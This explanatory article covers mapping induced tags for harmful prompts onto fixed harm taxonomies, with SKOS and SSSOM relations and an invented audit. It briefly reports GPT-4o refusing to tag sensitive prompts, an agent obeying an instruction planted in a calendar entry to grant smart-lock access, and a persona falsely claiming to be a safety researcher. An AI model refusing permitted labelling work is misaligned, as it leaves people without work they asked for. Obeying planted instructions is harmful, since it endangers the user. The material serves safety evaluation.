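# Reconciling induced tags with predefined safety and harm taxonomies

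## What are induced tags and fixed harm taxonomies?

Developers use datasets of harmful prompts to train AI models to refuse, and testers use them to check whether a model does refuse. Both need to know what kinds of harm a dataset contains. One way to find out is to have a person or a language model read each item, write free-form labels for whatever is in it, and group the labels afterwards. These labels are called *induced tags*. Another way is to sort every item into a *fixed taxonomy*, which is a list of harms that existed before anyone looked at the data.

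An invented prompt asks for a text message, apparently from a bank, to get an older customer to send back her login code. A language model with no list of tags to choose from might tag it "phishing message", "bank impersonation", "elderly target", "login code theft" and "text message writing". A fixed taxonomy gives a much shorter description. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazard categories for a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks. The prompt falls under nonviolent crimes, a category that covers fraud and scams as well as theft, arson, drug crimes, illegal manufacture of firearms, and hacking.

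An auditor (someone who checks what a dataset contains before a team relies on it) has good reason to want both induced tags and a fixed taxonomy. If a dataset has 1,000 prompts under nonviolent crimes, the auditor can compare that count with the count from any other dataset that uses the same taxonomy. But all 1,000 prompts could be about bank scams, which the tags would show and the count would not. Tags come only from items in the dataset, so if nobody wrote a prompt about money laundering, no tag for it appears and nothing in the tag list marks the gap. To find such gaps, the auditor needs a list made without looking at this dataset, because only such a list can include categories that none of its prompts fit.

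### How a language model makes induced tags

The current way of making tags goes back to InsTag, a method from Alibaba's research academy. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, wanted to measure how varied and how complex a set of training instructions is. They gave ChatGPT the user queries from a range of open-source instruction datasets, one query at a time, and asked for tags that name the user's intentions, with a brief explanation of each tag. Their prompt contained a few examples to settle the output format but no list of permitted tags, since they thought a closed list too rigid for everything people ask a chatbot. ChatGPT produced over 100,000 distinct tags. (An earlier passage in the same paper has "larger than 12 thousand", so the starting figure is rough.)

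In raw tags like these, the same idea appears in several spellings and at several levels of detail, so Lu and colleagues cleaned them in four steps.

1. They dropped every tag that occurred fewer than 20 times in the whole collection. This left 8,541 tags.
2. They merged by wording. They put all tags in lower case, replaced special characters with spaces and cut words back to their stems, so that "Information Retrieval", "information_retrieval" and "information retrieve" became one tag. This left 7,157.
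3. They merged by meaning. An embedding model turned each tag into a vector, a string of numbers that lies near the vectors of phrases with a similar sense, and a clustering algorithm joined tags whose vectors lay close together. "Request for more information" and "additional information request" both became "information request". This left 6,587.
4. They merged by co-occurrence. Some tags nearly always appear on the same query, such as "mathematics" and "math problem", and Lu and colleagues treated such a group as a single tag. They required a minimum support of 40 occurrences and a confidence of 99%, meaning that at least 99 in 100 queries with the one tag also had the other. They found 1,772 rules of this kind. They give no separate count of the tags left after this step, and the 6.6 thousand in their abstract matches the count after merging by meaning.

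A *tag cluster* is a group of tags that mean nearly the same thing and are counted as one. The final vocabulary is small mainly because the frequency filter removed more than 91,000 tags. Merging tags by wording and by meaning removed fewer than 2,000 in total. An uncommon kind of harm can lose its tag through this filtering.

Two later methods kept the open tagging but changed other steps. *TACOS* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to tag instructions together with their responses and cut about 50,000 tags to under 6,000 by similar cleaning. It then clustered the remaining tags and replaced each cluster's tags with one representative label. *From Tags to Trees* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a smaller model to write much finer tags and built them into a tree. An algorithm clustered the tags, and a language model named the clusters and moved misplaced tags. The method then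 repeated these steps on the cluster names.

Quality scores for such tags depend heavily on who is grading. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 2,000 tagged queries, it rated every tag correct in 96.1% of them. In another 2,000 cases, it judged that tags kept the same meaning across queries 86.6% of the time. Three human annotators, by majority vote, passed everything, but they saw only 40 cases. Niu and colleagues later tested the small model that Lu's team had trained to imitate ChatGPT's tagging. On 100 samples judged by GPT-4.1, it scored 0.25 for precision, against 0.82 for their own tagger, and 0.13 against 0.78 for how fine-grained the tags were. Niu's team built its benchmark around the fine-grained tags it was promoting, and it graded tags individually, whereas Lu's team graded whole queries. Even so, the gap between 96% and 25% is a reason not to take any single quality score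 for tags at face value.

All three teams wanted tags for choosing training data, not for sorting harmful content. Their tags describe what a user wants done, so "text message writing" is as correct a tag for the bank message as "phishing message", even though it doesn't identify any harm.

### Three fixed taxonomies

Version 1.0 of the AILuminate benchmark has the simplest list. Ghosh and colleagues divide its twelve hazards into three groups:

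- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive).
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards: sexual content, and specialized advice on elections, finance, health or law.

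The contextual hazards are harmful in some applications but not in others, so a tester may leave them out. For example, a chatbot for adults and one for children need different rules on sexual content.

Ghosh and colleagues use "hazard" strictly, to mean a potential source of harm, and their definitions apply to a model's response rather than to the prompt. A response may describe a violent crime or give information about it, but it may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The benchmark still assigns each prompt to one hazard, because each of its two sets of 12,000 prompts contains exactly 1,000 per hazard. This applies even to prompts where a bad response would break the rules for several hazards.

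The taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is much finer. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The top-level categories are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The researchers drew the categories from 24 documents: eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers of large AI models. They read every line, grouped related passages by hand, and reworded the risks so that each risk had the same name in every document. Prohibitions specific enough to stand alone became categories at the lowest level. For instance, Google's policy for its Gemma models was the only company policy to mention unlicensed accounting, so accounting became its own category.

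The team then grouped these categories into broader ones. For example, the third-level categories "advice in heavily regulated industries", "automated decision making" and "autonomous unsafe operation of systems" form the second-level category "operational misuses", which falls under system and operational risks at the top level. The team did not use language models at any stage, because a model might generate a risk that no document contains.

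The domain taxonomy of the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by a team led from MIT, has the widest scope. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier taxonomies and frameworks. They tried to sort these risks into one existing taxonomy and modified it until the sorting worked. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, and it covers 87% of the risks. Most of the rest were too vague to place or did not fit the team's definition of a risk.

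| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
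| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

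In this table, the bank message fits under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a much closer match than "nonviolent crimes". But some MIT categories are broader than AILuminate's. "Exposure to toxic content" covers hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts, child sexual abuse material and pornography, which AILuminate divides among at least five hazards. Several MIT subdomains, such as governance failure and competitive dynamics, describe conditions of a whole society or industry, so it is hard to imagine a single prompt that belongs under them.

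### Fixed taxonomies were also induced once

The three lists are fixed only in relation to the dataset an auditor wants to sort. People built each list earlier, working upward from other material. The AIR team describe their method as bottom-up and inductive, and it looks a lot like tagging, in which people read the text, name what is there, merge names that mean the same thing, and group the results. The MIT team revised their categories against 1,725 extracted risks.

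AILuminate's list has a similar history. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* how the working group drew up the categories for the earlier version. The group interviewed 12 civil society experts and reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, 50 safety datasets, 50 research and policy papers and 10 sets of community guidelines from industry. It then refined the definitions by writing prompts and seeing which categories they fell into.

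So tags and taxonomies differ in the evidence behind them, not in the procedure used to build them. A tag comes from an item in the dataset, while a category in AIR 2024 comes from a risk that a government or company wrote into a policy, whether or not anyone has ever typed such a request. Some of its categories, such as "subverting state power", come from policies that reflect Chinese regulation, and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes the enforcement of such rules as censorship. If an auditor finds no prompts in that category, it isn't obvious that the dataset has a safety gap.

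The MIT categories reflect what earlier writers thought worth listing, and those writers were selective. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and that 3% of frameworks include AI welfare. AILuminate comes closest to induced tags because its makers examined existing datasets, but they weighed those datasets against law and expert opinion. Each category had to involve an activity widely recognized as illegal, or a heightened risk to society or individuals.

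Induced tags and fixed taxonomies also differ in purpose. Lu and colleagues wanted to capture everything a user asks for in a query, so a query can have many tags; the average was 4.48 in a pool of 306,044 samples from four datasets. Vidgen and colleagues needed benchmark scores that could be added together, so they designed each prompt to fit only one hazard, which avoids counting it twice. They acknowledge that this left a gap in the early benchmark. Much of the real concern about weapons of mass destruction involves terrorism, but terrorism belonged to violent crimes, so no weapons prompts involved terrorists. They were considering letting prompts belong to several categories, but version 1.0 still assigns each prompt to one.

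Induced tags and fixed taxonomies also differ in who can change them. Anyone can rerun a tagger with a frequency cut-off of 5 instead of 20 and get a different vocabulary the same day, without asking for agreement. The AILuminate categories belong to a working group that decides changes by consensus. The early version had 13 hazards, including a separate one for elections, while version 1.0 puts election advice under specialized advice. In *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons calls version 1.0 the start of an iterative process. The MIT team takes recommendations from outside experts and decides for itself what to include. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more risk categories in the database. The AIR team intends to revise its list as laws and company policies change. An auditor can edit a private copy of any of these lists,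 but the resulting counts will no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

One small piece of evidence compares the two approaches on the same prompts. Ghosh and colleagues took AILuminate prompts, which suppliers had written to order in equal numbers for each of twelve hazards, and used the k-means algorithm to group them by similarity of meaning. GPT-4 then named the 13 groups. The number of groups means little, because k-means makes as many as its user requests, but the repeated names are more informative. GPT-4 used "violent crimes" and "intellectual property" twice each, which leaves at most eleven distinct names. If it took all its names from the hazard list, as the caption suggests, then two hazards each split into two groups, and at least one hazard had no group under its own name despite having as many prompts as the others.

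## What relations can hold between a tag and a category?

To compare a tagged dataset with a fixed taxonomy, an auditor needs a *mapping*, a table that states which fixed category each tag cluster belongs to and by what relation. People often leave out the relation. Matentzoglu, Balhoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)*, report from their work with biomedical data that many mappings are just two-column lists of matching terms. In such a list, "phishing" next to nonviolent crimes looks the same as "child sexual abuse" next to child sexual exploitation, even though phishing is only a small part of its category and the other tag means the same thing as its category.

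### Six relations

The table below gives an example of each relation, using AILuminate's hazards as the categories. The terms in the last column come from SKOS (Simple Knowledge Organization System), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for publishing thesauri and similar vocabularies in machine-readable form.

| Relation | Tag | AILuminate hazard | SKOS term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | child sexual abuse | Child sexual exploitation | exactMatch |
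| Close meaning | hate speech | Hate | closeMatch |
| Tag narrower than category | phishing | Nonviolent crimes | broadMatch |
| Tag broader than category | weapon making | Indiscriminate weapons | narrowMatch |
| Overlap with two categories | harassment | Sex-related crimes; nonviolent crimes | relatedMatch to each (nearest available) |
| No match | dependence on a companion chatbot | None | None |

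W3C's *SKOS Reference* requires only a high degree of confidence that two concepts are interchangeable across a wide range of search applications for them to be an exact match. For a close match, it's enough that they are interchangeable in some applications. The tag "hate speech" is only a close match for AILuminate's hate hazard. The hazard covers content that demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, which don't include political affiliation, but a language model given no definition might well tag abuse of a party's voters as hate speech. Mapping Commons' *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, a guide from the project behind the SSSOM format described below, calls "close" a hazy category and advises against using it because almost any mapping could pass as close.

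The tag "weapon making" covers both nerve gas, which AILuminate puts under indiscriminate weapons, and homemade guns, which it puts under nonviolent crimes. An auditor therefore can't assign the whole tag to one category and has to read the prompts and sort them.

Harassment is harder to record because it only partly overlaps with two hazards. Sexual harassment falls under sex-related crimes, and threats and intimidation fall under nonviolent crimes, but both hazards also include much that isn't harassment. None of the five SKOS terms means partial overlap. The closest is relatedMatch, which W3C defines only as an associative link, so the auditor should add a comment explaining the overlap. Mapping Commons would reserve relatedMatch for direct counterparts of different kinds, such as an apple and an apple tree, which would leave SKOS with no term for overlap.

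### Direction and chaining

The terms broadMatch and narrowMatch are easy to mix up. Each describes the concept on the right-hand side of the row, so the tag "phishing", which is narrower than nonviolent crimes, takes broadMatch. The SKOS vocabulary page from W3C (2004) labels broadMatch "has broader match", so the row can be read as "phishing has broader match nonviolent crimes". With the two sides swapped, "nonviolent crimes narrowMatch phishing" states the same fact. The other three terms apply equally in both directions.

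Recording a relation in the wrong direction makes the count wrong. If phishing has a broader match in nonviolent crimes, every phishing prompt is also a nonviolent crimes prompt, and a program can add the phishing prompts to that category's total. If the auditor writes narrowMatch by mistake, the row marks phishing as the wider concept, and a program that follows the relations will leave those prompts out of the total. For this reason, Mapping Commons considers exact and broad matches the most valuable for grouping data.

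An auditor who has mapped tags to AILuminate, and has another table from AILuminate to the MIT taxonomy, may want to join the two tables instead of mapping tags to MIT directly. SKOS supports this only where both links are exact matches. W3C deliberately did not let close matches chain, because small differences in meaning can add up to large errors over several steps. The problem is worse with looser relations. Drug dealing has a broader match in nonviolent crimes, and nonviolent crimes overlaps with MIT's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, so an auditor who followed both links would put drug dealing under fraud.

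### What an SSSOM table records

The Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) is a table format with one row per mapping. According to Mapping Commons' *SSSOM Official Data Model Documentation*, a row can hold:

- the two terms, with an identifier and a readable label for each;
- the relation between them, usually a SKOS term;
- the justification, meaning how someone arrived at the match, for instance by manual curation;
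- a confidence score from 0 to 1;
- the author, and separately anyone who reviewed the match;
- the name and version of the vocabulary that each term comes from.

Only the relation and the justification are required. For an audit, it makes sense to fill in the rest too, because without it nobody can tell a careful decision from a guess.

The confidence score measures how certain the mapping's author is that the stated relation holds, not how close the two terms are in meaning. In the documentation's sample table, which links a food company's database to a food ontology, "braeburn" has a broader match in "apple (whole)" with a confidence of 1.0. This means the author is certain that apple is the broader term. Likewise, an auditor can be fully confident that phishing belongs under nonviolent crimes without claiming that the two mean the same thing.

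SSSOM can also record a failed search. An auditor who finds no hazard for "dependence on a companion chatbot" can enter the special value NoTermFound in place of the hazard and name AILuminate as the vocabulary searched. If a hazard has no matching tag, NoTermFound can take the tag's place. If the auditor considered a match and rejected it, a separate field can negate the relation, so a row might state that chatbot dependence does *not* have a broader match in suicide and self-harm. These records are worth the extra work because, as Matentzoglu and colleagues explain, a reader can't tell from a missing row whether someone rejected the match or nobody looked for it.

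Another optional field gives the number of terms on each side and flags the three situations in which a mapping can mislead. A value of 1:0 marks an *unmatched tag*, which fits no category in the taxonomy. 0:1 marks an *empty category*, to which the auditor has assigned no tag or item. n:1 marks a *many-to-one mapping*, in which several tag clusters go into the same category.

### Mappings in IBM's AI Risk Atlas

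IBM already uses this format for AI risks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that has sorted its models and tests by one taxonomy and wants to adopt another. Without a mapping between the two, it would have to start again. IBM's own taxonomy, the AI Risk Atlas, groups risks by whether they originate in a model's inputs, during inference (when the model is running), in its outputs, or in non-technical matters. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists a further group for risks from AI agents.

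IBM's team keeps the links between taxonomies in SSSOM tables, and scripts load them into a knowledge graph (a network of linked entries). According to IBM's *Concepts*, the graph includes the MIT repository, AIR 2024 and AILuminate, along with risk lists from the US standards agency NIST and the software security group OWASP. IBM's tutorial *Preparing taxonomy mappings* covers the file that links the Atlas to AILuminate version 1.0.

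The Atlas entry for hallucination, where a model produces false or ungrounded content, lists confabulation from NIST and overreliance from OWASP under "Related Risks". Confabulation is more or less another name for hallucination. Overreliance means that users trust a model more than they should, which can happen whether or not it hallucinates. The entry displays both links the same way, although the underlying data can record the difference because IBM has separate fields for close, related, narrow and broad mappings.

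Errors in these links could have practical effects. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that estimates risks from a description of how a company plans to use AI, then recommends mitigations linked to those risks. If a link equates hallucination with overreliance, the company may get a mitigation for the wrong risk. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus* calls the mappings "proposed", which seems appropriate.

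IBM's team also has an easier job than an auditor working with induced tags, because both sides of an IBM mapping have written definitions to compare. An induced tag has at most a brief explanation from the model that wrote it, so the best evidence of what it means is the set of prompts labeled with it.

### Mismatches of kind

Some tags don't fit any category because they describe a different kind of thing. Among the tags on the fake bank message from the previous section, "phishing message" names a harmful act, "bank impersonation" names a tactic, "elderly target" names a victim, and "login code theft" names the user's goal. Other tags, such as "firearms", name only a topic. Fixed categories also describe different kinds of things. "Suicide and self-harm" is a harm, "nonviolent crimes" is a class of legal offences, and MIT's "dangerous capabilities" describes what a model can do.

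No rewording of "elderly target" will make it fit a single AILuminate hazard, because the tag describes who gets hurt and the hazards describe what happens to them. One prompt with this tag might be about stealing a pension, which is a nonviolent crime, and another about beating a patient in a care home, which is a violent one. "Crimes against older people" would be a clearer tag, but it would still cover both.

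AILuminate (Ghosh et al.) avoids this problem by recording tactics separately from hazards, giving every prompt both a hazard and a persona. The "naive" persona asks for harmful content directly, while the "knowledgeable" one knows a little about AI safety and might, for example, claim to be a safety researcher. Both personas appear under all twelve hazards, so nobody has to decide whether a false claim to be a researcher counts as fraud.

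An auditor can do the same by sorting induced tags by kind before mapping them. Tags for harms go into the mapping, and tags for tactics, victims and topics go into separate columns. SSSOM has optional fields for the kind of thing each term refers to, which make mismatches easier for a reviewer to spot. If a prompt has no harm tag, somebody has to read it and assign it to a hazard directly.

Even people who care about separating risks from their causes and from the mechanisms by which they surface find it hard to do so consistently. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, complain that most taxonomies mix the three. Their example is a catalogue that lists "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) alongside "dataset bias" (a mechanism) and "lack of team diversity" (a cause). They publish ten mappings from one of their own risks, worse outcomes for protected groups,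 to entries in eight outside frameworks. Nine are close matches and one is a broad match. One of the close matches is to a requirement to conduct an impact assessment, which they explain is not an exact match because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing.

That is a good reason not to call the match close either, and under Mapping Commons' guidance it would be a related match at most. Elsewhere in the paper, Galdon Clavell and colleagues give an *exact* match between a harm, the leakage of personal data, and an activity, the control "Prevent PII leakage" (PII is personally identifiable information).

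Every mapping from prompt tags to AILuminate's hazards involves one more mismatch, because the hazards apply to responses. If a model refuses to write a phishing message, its response contains no nonviolent crime. So "phishing has broader match nonviolent crimes" needs to mean that a response complying with the request would fall under nonviolent crimes.

### An invented dataset of 1,000 prompts

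The later calculations use an invented dataset of 1,000 harmful prompts in eight tag clusters. Each prompt belongs to exactly one cluster, chosen by the harm it involves. An auditor wants to know how well the dataset covers five of AILuminate's twelve hazards: nonviolent crimes, privacy, hate, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.

| Tag cluster (invented) | Prompts | AILuminate hazard | SKOS term |
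|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 300 | Nonviolent crimes | broadMatch |
| Payment fraud | 140 | Nonviolent crimes | broadMatch |
| Drug dealing | 10 | Nonviolent crimes | broadMatch |
| Finding a home address | 150 | Privacy | broadMatch |
| Covert surveillance of a partner | 60 | Privacy (also overlaps nonviolent crimes) | relatedMatch to each |
| Ethnic slurs | 190 | Hate | broadMatch |
| Disordered eating | 50 | Suicide and self-harm | broadMatch |
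| Dependence on a companion chatbot | 100 | No match | None |
| *No cluster* | 0 | Indiscriminate weapons | None |

This gives 450 prompts for nonviolent crimes, 210 for privacy, 190 for hate, 50 for suicide and self-harm, and none for indiscriminate weapons.

Most of these assignments fit the definitions that Ghosh and colleagues give. Nonviolent crimes include fraud and scams, which cover phishing and payment fraud. For drug crimes, the definition lists creating and using regulated substances but not selling them. These are only examples, so it is reasonable to include dealing. Ethnic slurs demean people for a sensitive personal characteristic, although the guidelines exempt fiction and educational material. Disordered eating is listed by name under suicide and self-harm.

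The privacy assignments are weaker. The privacy hazard covers responses that *contain* sensitive, non-public information, such as a home address, but a response may include an address that is publicly available. The surveillance cluster fits less well, because instructions for hiding a tracker in a partner's car contain no personal information. A strict reader could reasonably move the cluster to nonviolent crimes, which includes intimidation, psychological abuse and hacking, making the totals 510 for nonviolent crimes and 150 for privacy. The invented auditor uses the ordinary meaning of "privacy" and counts all 60 prompts there.

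Chatbot dependence doesn't fit any of AILuminate's twelve hazards. Suicide and self-harm comes closest, but it covers only intentional self-harm, and people who grow dependent on a chatbot don't usually set out to hurt themselves. Version 1.0 of the benchmark tests one prompt and one response at a time and leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated interactions, which helps explain the gap. The MIT taxonomy covers this cluster under overreliance and unsafe use, so "no match" is true only of AILuminate.

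The auditor can report three headline figures:

- **90% of prompts matched** (900 of 1,000). This is the share of the data that the taxonomy can describe.
- **7 of 8 clusters matched.** This is the share of the different kinds of content found by tagging that have a place in the taxonomy, whatever their size.
- **4 of 5 categories filled.** This is the share of the chosen hazards for which the dataset has at least one prompt.

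These figures can change independently. If the auditor merged phishing and payment fraud into one cluster, the cluster figure would drop to 6 of 7, but the prompts and the other two figures would stay the same. If someone added ten prompts about making nerve gas, all five categories would be filled, but the share of prompts matched would rise only from 90% to 90.1%. The category figure also depends on which hazards the auditor chose to check. The original dataset fills only 4 of the full twelve, or one third.

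The type of relation doesn't affect any of the three figures, and none of the seven matches is exact. If the auditor accepted only exact and broad matches, the surveillance cluster would no longer count, leaving 84% of prompts and 6 of 8 clusters matched. The category figure would stay at 4 of 5 because the home address prompts would still match the privacy category.

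## How is the mapping made, and how far can it be trusted?

The three main figures for the invented dataset assume that every row of the mapping is right. With eight clusters, an auditor can write those rows by hand in an afternoon. But Lu and colleagues ended up with more than 6,000 tags, and AIR 2024 has 314 categories at its lowest level, so at that scale a language model has to do most of the matching. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) gives the usual reason, that asking people about large vocabularies is expensive. Its system ranked in the top two in the biomedical track of a 2025 contest for matching vocabularies. That result may not carry over to harm categories, because their definitions are less settled than those of medical terms.

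### From cluster to category

The auditor first chooses whether to map single tags, clusters or items. Mapping single tags takes thousands of decisions about phrases with no context. Mapping clusters takes far fewer, but a cluster's name may fit only some of its items. Suppose 20 of the 50 "disordered eating" prompts ask for the dose of a slimming drug. Those might belong in AILuminate's specialized advice category, which includes health, and moving them would cut the suicide and self-harm category from 50 prompts to 30. Reading a few prompts from each cluster helps, but it can miss smaller mismatches. If 10% of a large cluster doesn't fit its name, a random sample of 20 prompts will include none of the mismatched ones about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Mapping every item avoids this problem but takes 1,000 decisions instead of eight.

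For a long taxonomy, the auditor then needs a shortlist, and can make one by comparing the tag's embedding with those of the category definitions and keeping the five or so nearest. Embeddings capture topic better than intent, so "suicide prevention" and "suicide methods" can land close together even though only one of them describes a harm. Slang causes the opposite problem, because the street name of a drug may lie far from any definition that mentions drugs. If the right category doesn't make the shortlist, nobody considers it again. AILuminate has only twelve hazards, so it's safer to skip the shortlist and compare each tag with all of them.

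Next, a language model judge compares the tag, ideally along with some of its prompts, with the full definition of each candidate, because names alone are a poor guide. For example, *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that screen out unsafe content, has a category for fraud and deception but lists phishing under cybersecurity threats.

The choice of judge also matters. Guard models are trained to detect unsafe content, but each learned its own list of categories. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, tested nine of them on a new list of 15 categories without further training. The best scored 41 out of 100 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results. General-purpose models sometimes refuse to assign tags. Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review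 of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, asked GPT-4o to tag prompts written to test image generators, and it frequently refused in sensitive categories such as child harm and violence.

The judge must also have a "no match" option. Without one, it would probably put the chatbot dependence cluster under suicide and self-harm, because no other hazard is closer. But a judge with this option may use it for prompts that are merely hard to classify. Bavalatti and colleagues gave their judge a "harmful other" class, and human checkers rejected about half of the labels it assigned to that class.

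A team that uses several models as judges can have people review the cases where the judges disagree. This misses any errors that the models share. People also disagree and make mistakes. Two researchers who checked harm labels for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, agreed only 71.7% of the time. For *HarmThoughts* (2026), a dataset of labeled sentences from models' reasoning, only 8 of 12 candidate annotators scored above 60% on a test that concentrated on similar-looking labels.

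Discarding disputed items would distort the counts in an audit, because categories with unclear boundaries would lose the most items. The practice is reasonable for training data, where clear examples are useful. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), for instance, keeps its image labels only where two models agree.

The last step is to test the finished labels on a sample that people have checked. The sample's size and design matter a lot, especially for rare categories.

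### Translating labels or re-labelling items

An auditor often starts with labels that a dataset's makers have already assigned. The auditor can map each old label to a category and apply that category to every item with the label, as with a tag cluster. The auditor can also ignore the old labels and categorize each item from scratch, which is called *re-labelling*.

Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, show how to translate carefully. They audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French that used at least ten incompatible labeling schemes, and translated the labels into six harm categories. They followed three rules:

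- Go by the label's definition in its source paper, not by its name. For instance, they list a "harassment/discrimination" label under hate speech, although they also have a harassment category.
- If a label covers two categories, record it under both and flag the split.
- If a label fits none of the six, record it as "out-of-framework" instead of forcing it in.

They describe mapping as "a documented judgment, not a measurement", and they kept the original labels word for word so that readers who disagree with the mapping can redo it.

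Even a perfect mapping inherits the original annotators' mistakes. When annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, they switched 27.5% of them between safe and unsafe. A classifier trained on the new labels had an average F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.800 with the old ones, so many of the changed labels were probably borderline cases rather than clear errors.

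WildGuardMix is also one of the nine datasets behind GuardZoo, the benchmark that Mo and colleagues built by re-labelling 32,460 conversations. They first matched the categories of the source datasets. For example, they merged WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" with "violence, aiding and abetting" from another dataset, BeaverTails. This left 19 categories. They then merged those that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15.

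They re-labeled the data instead of mapping the old labels directly, because direct mapping "introduces mismatch and noise", though they don't measure how much. They also had good reason to re-label because some of the datasets recorded only whether an item was safe or unsafe, and "unsafe" can't be translated into a particular harm.

Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each judged whether a conversation was safe and, if not, which of the 15 categories it violated. Mo and colleagues accepted a label only when all three models agreed on both questions. This settled 20,133 conversations, or 62%. Human annotators decided the other 12,327 using the category definitions and typical examples. The annotators came from a team of 20 to 30 people who had trained on the taxonomy and passed an exam.

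Mo and colleagues call GuardZoo "human-annotated", but people decided only 38% of its labels. The paper gives no error rate for the labels set by the three models alone, so it's unclear how often all three were wrong.

Re-labelling let GuardZoo record overlaps between categories, which a table mapping each old label to a single category would have missed. Of the unsafe conversations, 35% fall under more than one category. In one of them, a user asks an AI agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it by giving someone else permanent access to the user's smart lock. GuardZoo labels this as an agent safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behavior.

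For Omni-UBench, Wang and colleagues used a method that took less work. The dataset contains 183,977 samples of text, images, audio and video from 37 sources, and they sorted the harmful samples into ten categories. Most sources had clear labels compatible with these categories, so the team translated those labels directly. They re-labelled samples whose labels were missing, conflicting, or broad enough to cover several of the new categories.

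For the re-labelling, four language models each chose the single best category, and the most popular choice won if its votes exceeded a threshold. The paper gives two out of four as an example. This could mean that three models must agree, which is still looser than GuardZoo's rule, or that two votes are enough, which allows ties. People corrected samples with low agreement. Some of the models' mistakes may have come from the input. When an image or audio sample had no written version of the harmful request, the models saw only a caption or transcript that another model had produced.

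Wang and colleagues inspected every source by hand and revised their instructions until the models agreed satisfactorily with human annotators. But they don't give an error rate for the translated labels, so a direct comparison with GuardZoo isn't possible.

The difference in the amount of human work is easier to estimate. If the three-model rule had left the same share of Omni-UBench in dispute as it did in GuardZoo, people would have had to judge roughly 70,000 samples. Re-labelling can take much less work if one model does all of it. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) used a single guard model to re-label three datasets whose existing labels followed different criteria from its own. But with only one model, there are no disagreements to show which labels are doubtful.

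Translation takes the least work, but a single mistake can affect many prompts. In the invented dataset, a wrong row for phishing would misplace 300 prompts. Each re-labelling error misplaces only one prompt, but these errors can add up if the judge misreads the same kind of prompt every time.

For most coverage audits, a mixed approach like Wang and colleagues' seems best, as long as the auditor reads some items under each old label before translating it. Small categories are worth re-labelling in full because they contain few items and one misplaced cluster can change the count completely.

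### Accuracy in the text-to-image review

Bavalatti and colleagues offer better evidence on accuracy because they report it separately for each category. They collected 119,561 prompts from eight public datasets, which used different labels for much the same thing, such as "NSFW" and "sexual content". They therefore set the old labels aside and had GPT-4o Mini sort every prompt into one of AIR 2024's 16 second-level categories, giving it a definition and three examples of each category.

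They added two classes to the 16. "Benign" is for prompts with no recognizable harmful intent, including some whose writers disguised the harm too well for a person to spot it. "Harmful other" is a *residual category*, a class for whatever doesn't fit the named categories. The model assigned a second-level category first, then one of the third-level categories beneath it, so a mistake in the first made the second wrong too.

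To check the second-level labels, the team drew 1,000 prompts in proportion to the size of each category. The rarer categories had too few prompts, so the team added more until every category had at least 30, for a total of 1,316. They then marked each of the model's labels as correct or incorrect. The table shows some of the results.

| Category | Accuracy | 95% interval | Prompts checked |
|---|---|---|---|
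| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.94–0.97 | 491 |
| Criminal activities | 0.91 | 0.79–0.98 | 30 |
| Benign (added) | 0.89 | 0.85–0.92 | 258 |
| Hate/toxicity | 0.75 | 0.65–0.84 | 77 |
| Self-harm | 0.62 | 0.45–0.78 | 30 |
| Harmful other (added) | 0.49 | 0.37–0.60 | 66 |
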